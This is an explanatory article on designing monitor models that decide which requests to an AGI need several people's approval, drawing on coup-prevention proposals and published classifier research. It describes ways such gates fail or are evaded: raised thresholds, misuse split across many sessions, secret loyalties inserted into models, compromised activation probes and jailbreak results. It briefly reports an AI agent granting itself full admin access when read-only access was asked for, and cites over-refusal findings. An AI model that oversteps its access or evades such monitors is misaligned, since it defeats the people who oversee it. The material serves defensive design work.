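# Independent monitor models that decide which requests to an AGI need several people's approval

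## Why someone must decide which requests need several approvals

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at every kind of intellectual work. Multi-party approval is a rule that allows a given use of such a system only if several designated people consent. It is meant to stop any one person from using the system for private ends. Nobody appears to have published a working example for an AGI, but some papers propose parts of one. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, suggests sign-off by several people for some kinds of AI research and for orders to large groups of autonomous weapons. Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) sketches a board that would vote on major decisions inside a US government project.

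Suppose a government runs such a project, and its rules require three approvals for any use that touches control of the armed forces but none for ordinary administration. The head of the project asks the system for a plan to reassign forty military commanders over the coming year. Such plans are routine personnel work, but someone preparing a coup would also use one to get loyal people into the right posts. If the request counts as administration rather than control of the armed forces, the system writes the plan and the three approvers never learn that it exists.

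Approvers can only refuse requests that reach them, so whoever classifies a request decides whether the approvers have any power over it, however carefully the project picked them. A covered request is one that the rule says must go to the approvers, whether or not anyone notices that the rule applies.

### Five possible deciders

The simplest arrangement is to let requesters declare whether their own requests need several approvals. This adds no delay, but the head of the project has an obvious motive to answer falsely. People with no bad motive also let their own work through without scrutiny. Claude Code, a programming assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, has a manual mode in which users must approve each command unless they have already written a rule allowing it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line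 version had written such a rule by June 2026, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything.

A fixed list of uses that need approval takes the choice away from the requester. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes something close to this, a board that would approve or disapprove the use of the model for a series of research applications specified in advance, perhaps by simple majority where the decision is reversible and by supermajority where it may not be. Once the list is drafted, consulting it takes seconds. But whoever drafts it can abuse the process by leaving out a use, which then needs no approval. Gaps can also come from good intentions. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep the board out of strategic decisions as far as possible, partly to stop the board itself from gathering too much power, so the plan for the commanders might never come before it. A more basic difficulty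 is that someone still has to judge which requests each entry covers, such as whether "options for senior staff rotation" belongs under military command.

A human clerk could make that judgement, and could call to ask about odd wording. But a clerk needs a salary and takes minutes or hours to respond, which becomes unworkable when the system handles thousands of requests a day. Clerks also tire. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who confirm one prompt after another stop paying close attention. Anthropic later measured something like it with 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. In each session, the research vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. They were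 working in a test environment and had nothing at stake, and a clerk whose whole job is to spot covered requests would presumably do better, so the result is better read as a warning about high volume than as a forecast of a clerk's performance.

The head of the project can also pressure a clerk through promotion, transfer or dismissal, but a clerk can refuse or talk to a journalist. Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, told Filan in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that leaders who want to seize power are held back today because they need many human helpers, who have ethical standards of their own. Replacing the clerk with software removes one of those helpers.

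The main model, the powerful system whose use is at issue, could also decide which requests need several approvals. Forethought suggests a version of this, in which developers could train models not to assist with dual-use research, meaning work that serves both harmless and harmful ends, unless several people explicitly approve. This would take almost no extra resources, and no other decider is likely to understand the request as well. But a single failure would then compromise both the work and the check on it. Suppose somebody has trained a secret loyalty into the model, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. The same model would then write the plan for the commanders and classify it as routine.

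The remaining candidate is a monitor, a model or classifier separate from the main model that judges requests, outputs or actions. It works at machine speed, uses some computing power per request and isn't affected by boredom. In Anthropic's study, the company's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands the testers had faced, and its success rate stayed flat however long the session ran. Willison (2026), a software developer, pointed out on his weblog that this still leaves 11% unblocked, but he agreed that the classifier is better than asking people to approve every few steps.

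The head of the project can't threaten a monitor's career, but people train the monitor, write its instructions and can switch it off, and any of them could abuse that control or be ordered to. A small monitor may also fail to understand what a much more capable model is doing. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) cites this capability gap as a reason to build the classifier into the main model instead, but that would bring back the single point of failure. A project would probably combine a written list as the rule, a monitor to check every request against it, and a person to decide the cases the monitor finds doubtful.

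### From request to log

A gate is the whole arrangement that holds back a flagged request until the approvers allow or refuse it, or that reroutes it, for instance to a less capable system. With a monitor doing the sorting, the request about the commanders would go through roughly these steps:

1. The head of the project submits the request, and the gate intercepts it before the main model starts work.
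2. The gate attaches context, such as the requester's role and official duties, earlier requests on the same subject, and any order or schedule that the plan is supposed to carry out.
3. The monitor takes in the request, the context and the text of the rule, and returns a score for how likely the request is to be a covered one. Say it returns 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. The gate compares the score with a threshold, the score above which the monitor flags a request. With the threshold at 0.30 the gate flags this one. With the threshold at 0.50 it does not.
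5. An unflagged request goes straight to the main model. A flagged one waits for the three approvers, and if the rules forbid the use altogether, the gate refuses it without troubling them.
6. The log records the request, the context, the score, the threshold in force at the time, the outcome and the names of those who approved it.

The second step matters a great deal. Anthropic gives an example from programming. Sending code to a repository can be routine if the repository is private or a leak if it is public, so the company now gives its classifier that fact before the code is sent. For the commanders, the equivalent fact might be that the personnel office scheduled the rotation a year ago, or that the first transfers fall in the week before a disputed election. The request could be worded identically in both cases. If the head's own staff supply this context, they have a good deal of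 influence over the score.

The fourth step allows a less noticeable way to weaken the rule. Raising the threshold from 0.30 to 0.50 would let the request about the commanders through without several approvals, while the rule's wording stayed the same. The approvers would have no reason to notice unless they could see the setting.

### Requests, outputs and actions

The steps above screen the request, which is the earliest point at which a monitor can intervene. A monitor can also screen the output, here the finished plan, or the actions an AI agent takes to carry out the plan, such as sending transfer orders. Screening later provides better evidence but leaves less time to intervene. For example, a finished plan that ranks officers by their attitude to the head of state reveals much more than a request for "staffing options".

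An AI's actions can also go beyond an innocent request. Anthropic reports that someone at the company asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier caught the mismatch. A monitor that checked only requests would have missed it, because the request was harmless.

The second choice is whether to block a request until it is approved, or let the work proceed, log it and have people review it afterwards. Forethought proposes both options for dual-use AI research. The model could withhold its help until several people sign off, or it could help by default, with reviewers later checking the logged activity against the official duties of the person who asked. Later review doesn't delay users, and it can detect patterns of misuse that only show across many sessions, which is why Forethought wants it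 alongside real-time monitoring. But some actions can't be reversed. Once the new commanders are in post, for example, the reviewers may no longer have anyone to report to. For a use like that, blocking has to be the main safeguard, and review can then find what the gate let through.

### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

A monitor can make two kinds of error. Its miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of covered requests that it fails to flag. Its false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of ordinary requests that it flags. How much harm each error does depends on the base rate, the share of all requests that are covered. The invented figures below are for a project that handles 10,000 requests a month.

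| | Covered requests | Ordinary requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 199 | 244 |
| Let through | 5 | 9,751 | 9,756 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is 5 out of 50, or 10%. The false-alarm rate is 199 out of 9,950, or 2%, and the base rate is 50 out of 10,000, or 0.5%. Ordinary requests are so much more common than covered ones that, even with a false-alarm rate of 2%, only 45 of the 244 flagged requests, fewer than one in five, need several approvals. Three busy approvers who find that four out of five cases are harmless will start to skim, because of the same approval fatigue that made the clerk unreliable. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the five missed requests but cause more false alarms.

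Someone running a real gate would not know the bottom-left figures in this table until somebody went through the log, because a missed request looks like any other request that the monitor released. Developers instead estimate the miss rate on test cases, and the estimate depends on which cases they use. Anthropic's classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. On a separate set of synthetic attacks, it missed 12% before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Anthropic warns against taking the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

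### Guarding against the model, or against its commander

Using one model to check another owes much to AI control, a field of research on how to use AI systems safely even if they try to subvert the people overseeing them. In trusted monitoring, a weaker model that its developers judge unlikely to scheme (to feign cooperation while pursuing its own aims) checks the work of a stronger model that might. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists combining humans with weaker, relatively trusted systems among its research frontiers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) states that nobody has yet demonstrated a full safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting) for a powerful model based on control techniques.

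Researchers designed trusted monitoring on the assumption that the model might be the threat. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) applies the same assumption to government, treating an AI model with access to a department's systems as a possible insider threat, to be watched continuously and blocked when it misbehaves. In the example of the commanders, however, the model may be behaving exactly as its developers intended, and the danger comes from the person giving it orders. Forethought considers insiders, especially senior executives, the most significant threat to the security of an AI project. Davidson told Filan that someone worried about coups should worry more about "legitimate" deployments of a model than about rogue ones.

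This changes what it takes to trust a monitor. A small model with no aims of its own passes control researchers' test, but it might still follow any instruction from the office of the head of the project. Identity checks don't help much either. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* would pair its classifiers with user verification, so that verified people get specialised knowledge and adversaries don't, but the head of the project would be among the most thoroughly verified users. A scheming model has to get past the monitor, whereas the head of the project may have the authority to retrain it, raise its threshold or suspend the whole gate during an emergency.

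The two threats can also combine if a person deliberately builds a disloyal model. Davidson expects this to be harder to detect than accidental misalignment, because a human attacker can prepare the model to pass the tests, while an accidentally misaligned model must work out how to pass them without help.

Forethought concedes that a leader set on seizing power could remove many safeguards of this kind. It expects them to be harder to remove the better established they are and the less they slow down legitimate work, and it warns that overcautious rules are easier to remove. By that argument, the 199 false alarms in the table would annoy the approvers and also give the head of the project a respectable reason to switch the monitor off.

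## Forethought's rules against AI-enabled coups and what a monitor would have to recognise

A monitor can only apply rules that someone has written. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's April 2025 report for Forethought contains candidate rules meant to stop one person or a small group from using advanced AI to seize control of a state. The report covers AI systems that outperform the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

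Forethought identifies three risk factors for AI-enabled coups. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Somebody inside an AI project could build secret loyalties into its systems, which could pass those loyalties on to later systems, until some that run military equipment had them too. And a few people could gain exclusive access to the most capable systems, giving them an unmatched advantage in planning, persuasion and hacking. Screening requests probably helps most with exclusive access, because someone who needs two colleagues' consent can no longer use the systems' capabilities alone. It helps less with secret loyalties, because a monitor might catch the request to train one in, but there may be no further request to catch once the loyalty is in place.

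Forethought proposes writing rules against AI-enabled coups, which it calls preliminary, into model specs (documents that set out how a developer wants its models to behave) and into contracts between AI companies and governments. Under these rules, AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone get round a project's security or insert a secret loyalty. No single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Armed forces should develop their AI with several independent providers, and weapons research should have substantial government oversight. Government AI should not serve partisan interests, and tools for strategy should be available to as many people as possible.

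A monitor can help enforce a rule only if the rule depends on what someone asks the system for. Several of these rules depend instead on other decisions, such as whether an army's procurement staff buy from two suppliers or whether the opposition gets accounts for a strategy tool.

### Where several people would have to sign off

The clearest case is military command, where Forethought offers two ways to keep one person from controlling too many autonomous weapons. Armies could keep their existing hierarchy and put junior officers in charge of small groups of weapons, so that a general could command a large force only through human subordinates. Or a large group of weapons could act together, but only on orders that several people had approved. Bigger changes of objective could need more approvers, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

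Under the sign-off proposal for dual-use AI research, the more computing power a project uses, the more signatures and the closer review it could need, because larger projects are more likely to produce secret loyalties that nobody else can detect.

Forethought also suggests requiring multi-party permission for access to models that have no guardrails and will help with harmful requests an ordinary model would refuse. A project could restrict access to an existing model of this kind without a monitor, by requiring two people to unlock it. But an employee without access may be able to make another one, because any fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new data) could produce a model that breaks the original spec, and technical staff fine-tune models all the time in the course of research. The monitor would therefore have to screen fine-tuning jobs as well.

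The report does not require sign-off for hacking or political strategy. For hacking, it recommends that several people, with AI assistance, monitor and review early defensive use and any offensive use. For political strategy, it relies on wide access and on training systems to follow only orders that match the official purpose of the institution they serve. A project that wanted to require approval in either area would have to write its own rule.

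### The rules as a classification task

Suppose a project does so and requires three approvals for sensitive requests in all four areas. These invented requests show what its monitor would have to sort.

| Use | Clearly covered | Clearly ordinary | The text alone cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | "Send all 600 armed drones in the northern command to the coast." | "Draft a battery replacement schedule for the northern command's drones." | "Move 200 cargo drones to the depot beside parliament by Friday." |
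| Cyber | "Write a working attack on the neighbouring state's air-defence network." | "Explain to new staff how to turn on two-step login." | "Find every weakness in the email system that legislators use." |
| AI research | "Remove the refusal training from a copy of the model so we can test what it knows about weapons." | "Find out why this training run keeps running out of memory." | "Fine-tune the model on the attached 4,000 conversations." |
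| Political strategy | "Set out the legal options for postponing the election during an emergency." | "Summarise the public's responses to the rail bill." | "List what each member of the budget committee wants and what would win their vote." |

Forethought argues that what a machine could do matters more than its intended function, and would apply similar guardrails to general-purpose robots that someone could quickly turn into a military force. The drones beside parliament might be there for flood relief, but the monitor would still need to know whether they can carry weapons, which the request doesn't mention.

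The email request shows how defensive and offensive hacking overlap. A security team has to find weaknesses before it can patch them, and a spy would start by looking for the same weaknesses. Forethought concludes that it may be hard to train a model to help with defence but not offence. It also says that governments may want to use offensive hacking against foreign adversaries while preventing its use against domestic targets, so a blanket refusal wouldn't suit them.

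A monitor could not judge the fine-tuning job from the instruction alone, because everything that matters is in the attachment. Even if it read all 4,000 conversations, it might miss a few that teach the model to favour one person. The budget committee request is for work that a government's legislative staff do every day. Forethought gives lobbying as its example of a legal activity that shades into coup-related misuse.

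The table omits requests that nobody should be able to approve. Forethought would ban any hack against the government, the AI developers or the organisations overseeing them if it could enable a coup. The monitor therefore needs at least three labels: ordinary, covered and forbidden. The line between covered and forbidden can depend on a request's purpose. Inserting a secret loyalty into a model is among the worst things a researcher could ask for, but people who study how to detect secret loyalties may have to train models that have them.

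Using legality as the test would not solve this. Some acts that could enable a coup, including the insertion of secret loyalties, may not be illegal, and in a constitutional dispute each side will claim that the law supports it. A monitor also can't count on finding a plot. Forethought thinks the most plausible scenarios begin with someone who wants much less than total control. Davidson similarly described executive coups to Filan as a gradual removal of checks and balances. He gave Venezuela as the best case study, where it is hard to say exactly when the coup happened. The early requests in such a process might show no intent to seize power because the requester doesn't yet have any.

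### Misuse spread over many sessions

Suppose the head of the project seeks a plan to reassign forty commanders through a series of smaller requests, without ever asking for the whole plan. Over two months, the head's office asks for the commanders' service records, a digest of their public speeches, a list of posts that fall vacant before the election, a comparison of two candidates for the capital's garrison, and a draft transfer order. Any personnel office might make each of these requests.

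A rough calculation shows what a monitor loses by scoring the five requests one at a time. The base rate in the earlier table is one covered request in 200, or odds of 1 to 199. If, for illustration, each of the five requests is three times as likely to come from someone purging the officer corps as from someone doing routine personnel work, then each multiplies the odds by three, and after *n* requests they stand at 3ⁿ to 199.

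| Requests considered together | Odds that the work is covered | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 199 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 81 to 199 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 243 to 199 | 0.55 |

With the threshold at 0.30, a monitor that judged each request alone would flag none of them, while one that kept a history would flag the fifth.

This calculation is optimistic because it treats the requests as independent evidence. Someone planning an ordinary reshuffle would probably make several of them too, so each new request should count for less than the last. The monitor would also have to recognise the five requests as one piece of work, even though the office could spread them across five employees' accounts. Counting requests over a long period can also be unfair to people who make them all year as part of their job. An honest personnel officer would cross the threshold quite quickly unless the monitor took her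 duties into account.

### Context, logs and later review

To decide on the request about the email system, a monitor would need to know whether the requester is responsible for securing the system and whether any vulnerability found is then fixed. Forethought suggests that an AI could monitor people who find an important vulnerability until they have verifiably patched it. Forethought would also exclude people such as project executives and the staff who do a model's final training from this defensive work, because they are well placed to insert secret loyalties. A senior role can therefore count for or against a request.

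Some of a request's context is much easier to check than its purpose. A project records anyway how many drones an order covers and how many chips are reserved for a training run, and a simple counter could compare these numbers with a limit. Forethought's sliding scale for computing power would work this way. A project would do well to base as much of its rule as it can on such numbers and leave the monitor to judge the rest.

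Checking requests against official duties works worst for the people at the top. If a junior researcher asks how to win over the budget committee, the request is plainly outside her job. A head of state's duties include the army, the budget and relations with the legislature, so almost everything in the table of example requests would match them. Forethought's other test, whether the work serves the public rather than a politician or party, is stricter, but it requires the monitor to judge the purpose of a request, which checking duties was supposed to settle.

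Logging lets reviewers use evidence that didn't exist when the request arrived, such as where the cargo drones went or whether the patch appeared. Forethought wants more than one person to see these records. It says trusted outsiders, such as auditors and legislators from several political parties, should at least receive logs and transcripts of how a project uses any powerful capability it withholds from them. It also wants AI systems to alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup.

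The requester must not be able to alter the log. This is especially hard to ensure for hacking, because the capability under review might be good enough to break into the system that reviews it. Forethought asks for strong arguments that this can't happen, even with capabilities that nobody has measured yet. One such argument might be that the project tests new hacking abilities only under real-time monitoring, which would detect an attack on the monitoring system before it succeeded.

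Reviewers also have to keep up with development. Hastings-Woodhouse estimates that if automated research made development thirty times faster, human oversight could need thirty times as many hours or more, and therefore proposes a hard limit on the speed-up. A project short of reviewers' time might use the monitor to select which logs people read, but then a request that the monitor missed could easily go unread.

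### Who settles the doubtful cases

Even with full context, the rules won't clearly cover some requests. Forethought considers three ways for an AI system to settle such cases and finds a danger in each. It was writing about systems that follow the rules in their own work, for example when deciding whether to obey an order. A monitor only decides whether three people see a request, but its developers would have to choose among the same three ways. The 200 cargo drones are a good test case. Suppose the rule reads "orders to large groups of autonomous weapons need three approvals".

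Developers could train the monitor to follow the intent of whoever wrote the rule. This works well when a rule is badly worded, but Forethought thinks it gives the rule's writers far too much power, because they could have intentions that no other reader would find in the text. If the drafter works for the head of the project and meant the rule to cover only armed aircraft, the monitor would release the cargo drones without several people's approval, under an exemption that the approvers could not find in the rule. The people who write the monitor's instructions and choose its training examples would also gain this power. A project could count only intentions published alongside the rule, but the monitor would then be interpreting a longer text.

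A committee could interpret the rule instead, and the monitor could learn to predict its judgments. Courts already do something similar for the law. Forethought worries that a committee could stage a coup if powerful AI systems deferred to it completely. If a supreme court claimed the powers of the legislature and the executive today, the army would probably ignore it, but machines trained to defer would not. This objection is weaker for a monitor, because a committee that only decides what the approvers see can't command anyone. It could still let through requests that the approvers should see. If the head of the project appoints the members, for example, they could rule that cargo drones aren't weapons, and the monitor would learn to do the same. If the approvers sit on the committee themselves, they can expand the set of requests that need their approval.

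Forethought finds it more promising to predict what the committee would say if its members were in their right minds and acting in good faith. Davidson suggested the same to Filan, using Supreme Court judges as the committee. Filan objected that good faith is hard to define, and Davidson replied that AI systems can work with fuzzy terms much as people do. He may be right, but a monitor built this way would be hard to audit, because whenever its prediction differed from a real ruling, its developers could answer that the real committee had acted in bad faith. Whoever labels the training examples would also decide what good faith requires.

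The third method is to rely on the text alone and have the monitor judge what a reasonable reading of it would be. This shifts influence from drafters and committees to the people who train the monitor's sense of "reasonable", and to anyone who can find a loophole. A cargo drone isn't a weapon on an ordinary reading, so this monitor would release the order too. Forethought says developers could train a system to treat such loopholes as unreasonable, but expects the judgement calls to become difficult quickly. As a mild example, Filan noted that the US constitution provides for an army and a navy but doesn't mention an air force, and said he was only 90% sure that having one is constitutional. A monitor that read a rule about "the army and the navy" literally would let through every order to a bomber.

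Better drafting would help under all three methods. If the rule covered any large group of machines that someone could quickly turn into weapons, the drafter and the committee would find it harder to claim that cargo drones were exempt. Similarly, Forethought's most robust recommendation is to spend an extremely large amount of effort and computing power looking for edge cases in advance, including absurd and controversial ones, and to test both the models and their rules against them. For a gate, this could produce a file of decided cases that the approvers could read and dispute before the monitor handled a live request. It would also be harder for a drafter to slip in private intentions later.

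A monitor can also flag any request it can't decide on, which seems the right default for irreversible actions. This gives the approvers the final say, but it also causes more false alarms and leaves whoever sets the threshold for flagging with a good deal of influence.

### Proposals for a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse and Forethought both discuss how to run a single national AGI project, but neither proposes that a separate model decide which requests need several approvals.

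Besides ruling on research applications, Hastings-Woodhouse's board would approve the training of large models at each new level of computing power. It would also vote before a model gained access to more systems, data or computing resources, and at these checkpoints it would need a supermajority. The technical teams would bring each decision to the board with a safety case. These are occasional decisions about whole categories of use, so the proposal has no step for sorting individual requests. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that there is no clear line between the technical safety questions meant for the board and the strategic questions kept from it. For example, the board might be able to judge whether a model's forecasts are misleading, but not how an adversary would react to them. The paper excludes the risk of concentrated power from its scope, but it lists an internal coup among the crises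 to plan for, with emergency shutdowns or military intervention as possible responses.

Forethought's list for a centralised project is more directly about coups. It includes formal rules for how people may use the AI, checks and balances between senior officials, and oversight by several government bodies, among them legislative committees and courts. Especially high-stakes decisions could need approval from several senior officials, or even from the legislature. The list doesn't include a model that would route requests to them. Elsewhere the report recommends real-time monitoring to enforce rules on use, but doesn't connect it to these approvals.

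Centralisation would also make a good monitor harder to find. Forethought points out that several projects of similar ability could deploy systems that monitor each other, which is not possible when one project is far ahead. Davidson gave Filan the example of a military robot controlled by one company's system that another company's system can shut down. A single project would have to build both systems itself or let an outside body control the monitor. Davidson still thought a very carefully designed central project could make a coup less likely than it was in August 2025, when very little constrained the AI companies, but he expected several regulated projects to do better. He agreed with Filan that somebody still had to work out how to structure a central project.

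## Constitutional Classifiers: training a monitor from written rules

Once a project has written its approval rule, it has to turn the text into a working monitor. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for a similar task, keeping its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what a model may and may not discuss, and had a language model write examples of both. It then trained classifiers on those examples to block jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training.

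### From written lists to a trained classifier

The constitution for chemical weapons has two lists. One forbids help with acquiring, making or delivering the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly, and with evading those controls. The other permits ordinary chemistry and anything unrelated to chemistry, even crimes such as counterfeiting, because this classifier screens only for chemical weapons.

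The same steps could produce a monitor for a rule on military appointments. The right-hand column is invented.

| Step | Chemical weapons | Military appointments |
|---|---|---|
| Write the lists | Forbidden: purifying a restricted chemical. Permitted: explaining how soap works. | Covered: planning the transfer of ten or more commanders. Ordinary: booking one commander's leave. |
| Generate examples | A model writes requests and answers for the listed categories. | A model does the same with made-up officers, posts and dates. |
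| Vary the examples | Software translates and paraphrases them, and disguises some as known jailbreaks. | Software also rewrites them as spreadsheets, memos and office jargon. |
| Train | A language model learns to label content harmful or harmless. | It learns to label requests ordinary, covered or forbidden. |
| Set the threshold | Developers catch as many jailbreaks as they can within a limit on false alarms. | The limit is the number of cases the approvers can read properly. |

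In this first version, one classifier read the request and another read the answer as the main model produced it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system cut the answer off if that estimate crossed the threshold. A gate could check the plan for the forty commanders in the same way and cut it off when it began to rank officers by political loyalty.

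Sharma and colleagues found that including examples from the permitted list improved robustness by over 40%, even though the training data already contained a fixed pool of harmless text. They think these examples help the classifier recognise the harmless requests used to set its threshold, so the threshold can be lower and the classifier misses fewer attacks. The drafter of an approval rule's ordinary list therefore has a good deal of power. Someone who added "seasonal rotation of commanders" to it would train the monitor to release requests that the approvers need to see, so the approvers should check both lists.

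The examples came from a "helpful-only" model, which has no guardrails. Forethought wants multi-party permission for models of this kind. A project building a monitor would probably need one too, since an ordinary model might refuse to write realistic requests for a purge. Building the monitor could therefore require several people's approval.

Sharma and colleagues also got better results by starting from a model without safety training, probably because safety training had already shaped what the other candidates classed as harmful. This could be a particular problem in a monitor for abuse of power. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) found that safety-trained models refused 75.4% of requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd, illegitimate or open to justified exceptions. A monitor built on such a model might rate an officer's request for help resisting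 an unlawful order as more suspicious than the order itself.

### What the first version achieved

The best-known figures for the 2025 work come from two systems. The first was a prototype that 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking, for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would have made it impractical to use.

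A software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer, which made one report initially look like a universal jailbreak. An approval gate could fail in the same way if the monitor correctly flagged a request but the surrounding software let it through.

The second system had a longer permitted list and refused far less. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that, of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the protected one. Refusals rose by a statistically insignificant 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and computing costs rose by 23.7%.

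In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack this system. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. For five days nobody cleared all eight questions, but then four participants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic made the attack easier than usual by grading answers automatically and leaving the classifiers unchanged throughout. If the head of an AGI project tried to get past a monitor, they would also get useful feedback, because a request answered within seconds evidently never went to the approvers.

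### Screening whole exchanges in two stages

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in the 2025 design. Attackers could spread a harmful request across innocent-looking material for the main model to reassemble, or get the main model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. This made it harder for attackers to find disguises that worked, but used 50% more computing power than the earlier pair of classifiers.

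To save compute, a smaller classifier screens all traffic first and passes anything suspicious to the exchange classifier. It never refuses requests, so it can raise many false alarms without annoying users. In the final system, this first stage is a linear probe, a very small classifier that takes the main model's internal activity as input. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to an exchange classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model.

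Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost, 2025 design = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
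| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction in computation compared with the exchange classifier alone, which uses the most computation of any system in the table. Compared with the 2025 design, the reduction is about 29-fold. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.0.

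The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month in which the final system scored live traffic in the background. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original classifiers, but the baseline is a 0.38-point increase in refusals measured a year earlier on a different sample. The rebuilt 2025 design refused 0.073%, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

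The evidence on robustness is encouraging but thin. In an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system and no universal jailbreak. At the rate found for two classifiers in sequence, the same number of attempts would have produced 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time. The table therefore can't establish that adding the probe made the system safer, though it does suggest that the large reduction in computation didn't make it much less safe. Experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

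Two-stage screening works for any rule, and Claude Code's auto mode applies it to an AI agent's actions. In the invented project from the base-rate table, 50 of 10,000 requests were covered, and the monitor sent the approvers 45 of them along with 199 false alarms. Suppose instead that a first stage that uses little compute escalates 48 of the 50 covered requests and about 500 ordinary ones (5%). If a more careful second stage then flags 45 of the 48 and a tenth of the 500, the approvers see about 95 requests. Nearly half of those are covered, up from fewer than one in five, and the gate misses five covered requests, as before. The second stage can't recover the two covered requests that the first stage released, so the threshold for escalation should be low.

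*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant that Google DeepMind tested on requests for help with cyberattacks. The system uses the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low, and sends the remaining requests to a language model. It sent about 8% of requests to the language model and cost about a fiftieth as much as using that model alone. It also made slightly fewer errors, though the error bars were wide.

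### What a probe gains and loses by reading the main model

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the activations, *w* the weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The main model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model.

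A probe can also be surprisingly accurate. On stored jailbreak attempts, Anthropic's probe almost matched the classifier based on Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. It draws on the main model's processing of the request, which should help with the capability gap between a small monitor and a much stronger model. Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activity than its final answer. Combining the probe with the separate classifier worked well because their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers.

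That makes the probe a useful second check against an outsider with a clever prompt, but it isn't independent of whoever controls the main model. If someone trained a secret loyalty into the model, that training might also change how the model represents requests from the head of the project, so that the probe no longer detected them. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes against hostile prompts, but not against a model that an insider had altered. Even honest updates can change the main model's activations, so developers would need to recheck the probe after each one and perhaps retrain it. An outside body running the monitor would also depend on the project for access to the activations.

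A compromised probe would be especially harmful because of how Anthropic combines its scores. The probe alone clears about 94.5% of traffic. When it escalates an exchange, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Suppose the classifier gives the plan for the commanders a raw score of 2, a probability of 0.88, while a compromised probe gives it −4. The combined score is −1.3, a probability of about 0.21, and a gate with a threshold of 0.30 would release the plan. In practice, a probe that scored the plan this low would probably not have escalated it.

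A gate meant to restrain insiders should therefore let a probe add flags but never clear a request. A separate classifier would read every request, and either the probe or the classifier could send one to the approvers. This gives up most of the saving and causes more false alarms, but a project with 10,000 requests a month, far fewer than Anthropic handles, can afford to run the classifier on all of them.

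Probes can also do badly when a monitor has to read a long history. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts performed poorly on long ones. They improved the results by having the probe pick out the highest-scoring points in a text, so that a long harmless passage couldn't dilute a short harmful one. That would help a monitor catch a single incriminating sentence in a large file, but it would help much less with the five requests from the head's office, none of which is incriminating alone.

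### From dangerous topics to abuse of power

Chemical weapons suit this method because a request's topic largely shows whether it is harmful. A treaty lists the chemicals, and few people have an innocent reason to ask how to turn one into a weapon. Even so, the 2025 classifiers wrongly flagged some legitimate requests close to the line. They flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general-knowledge test but 26% of those in a much harder scientific test. A military personnel office would have the same problem as the advanced chemists, because so much of its everyday work resembles the work that the rule covers.
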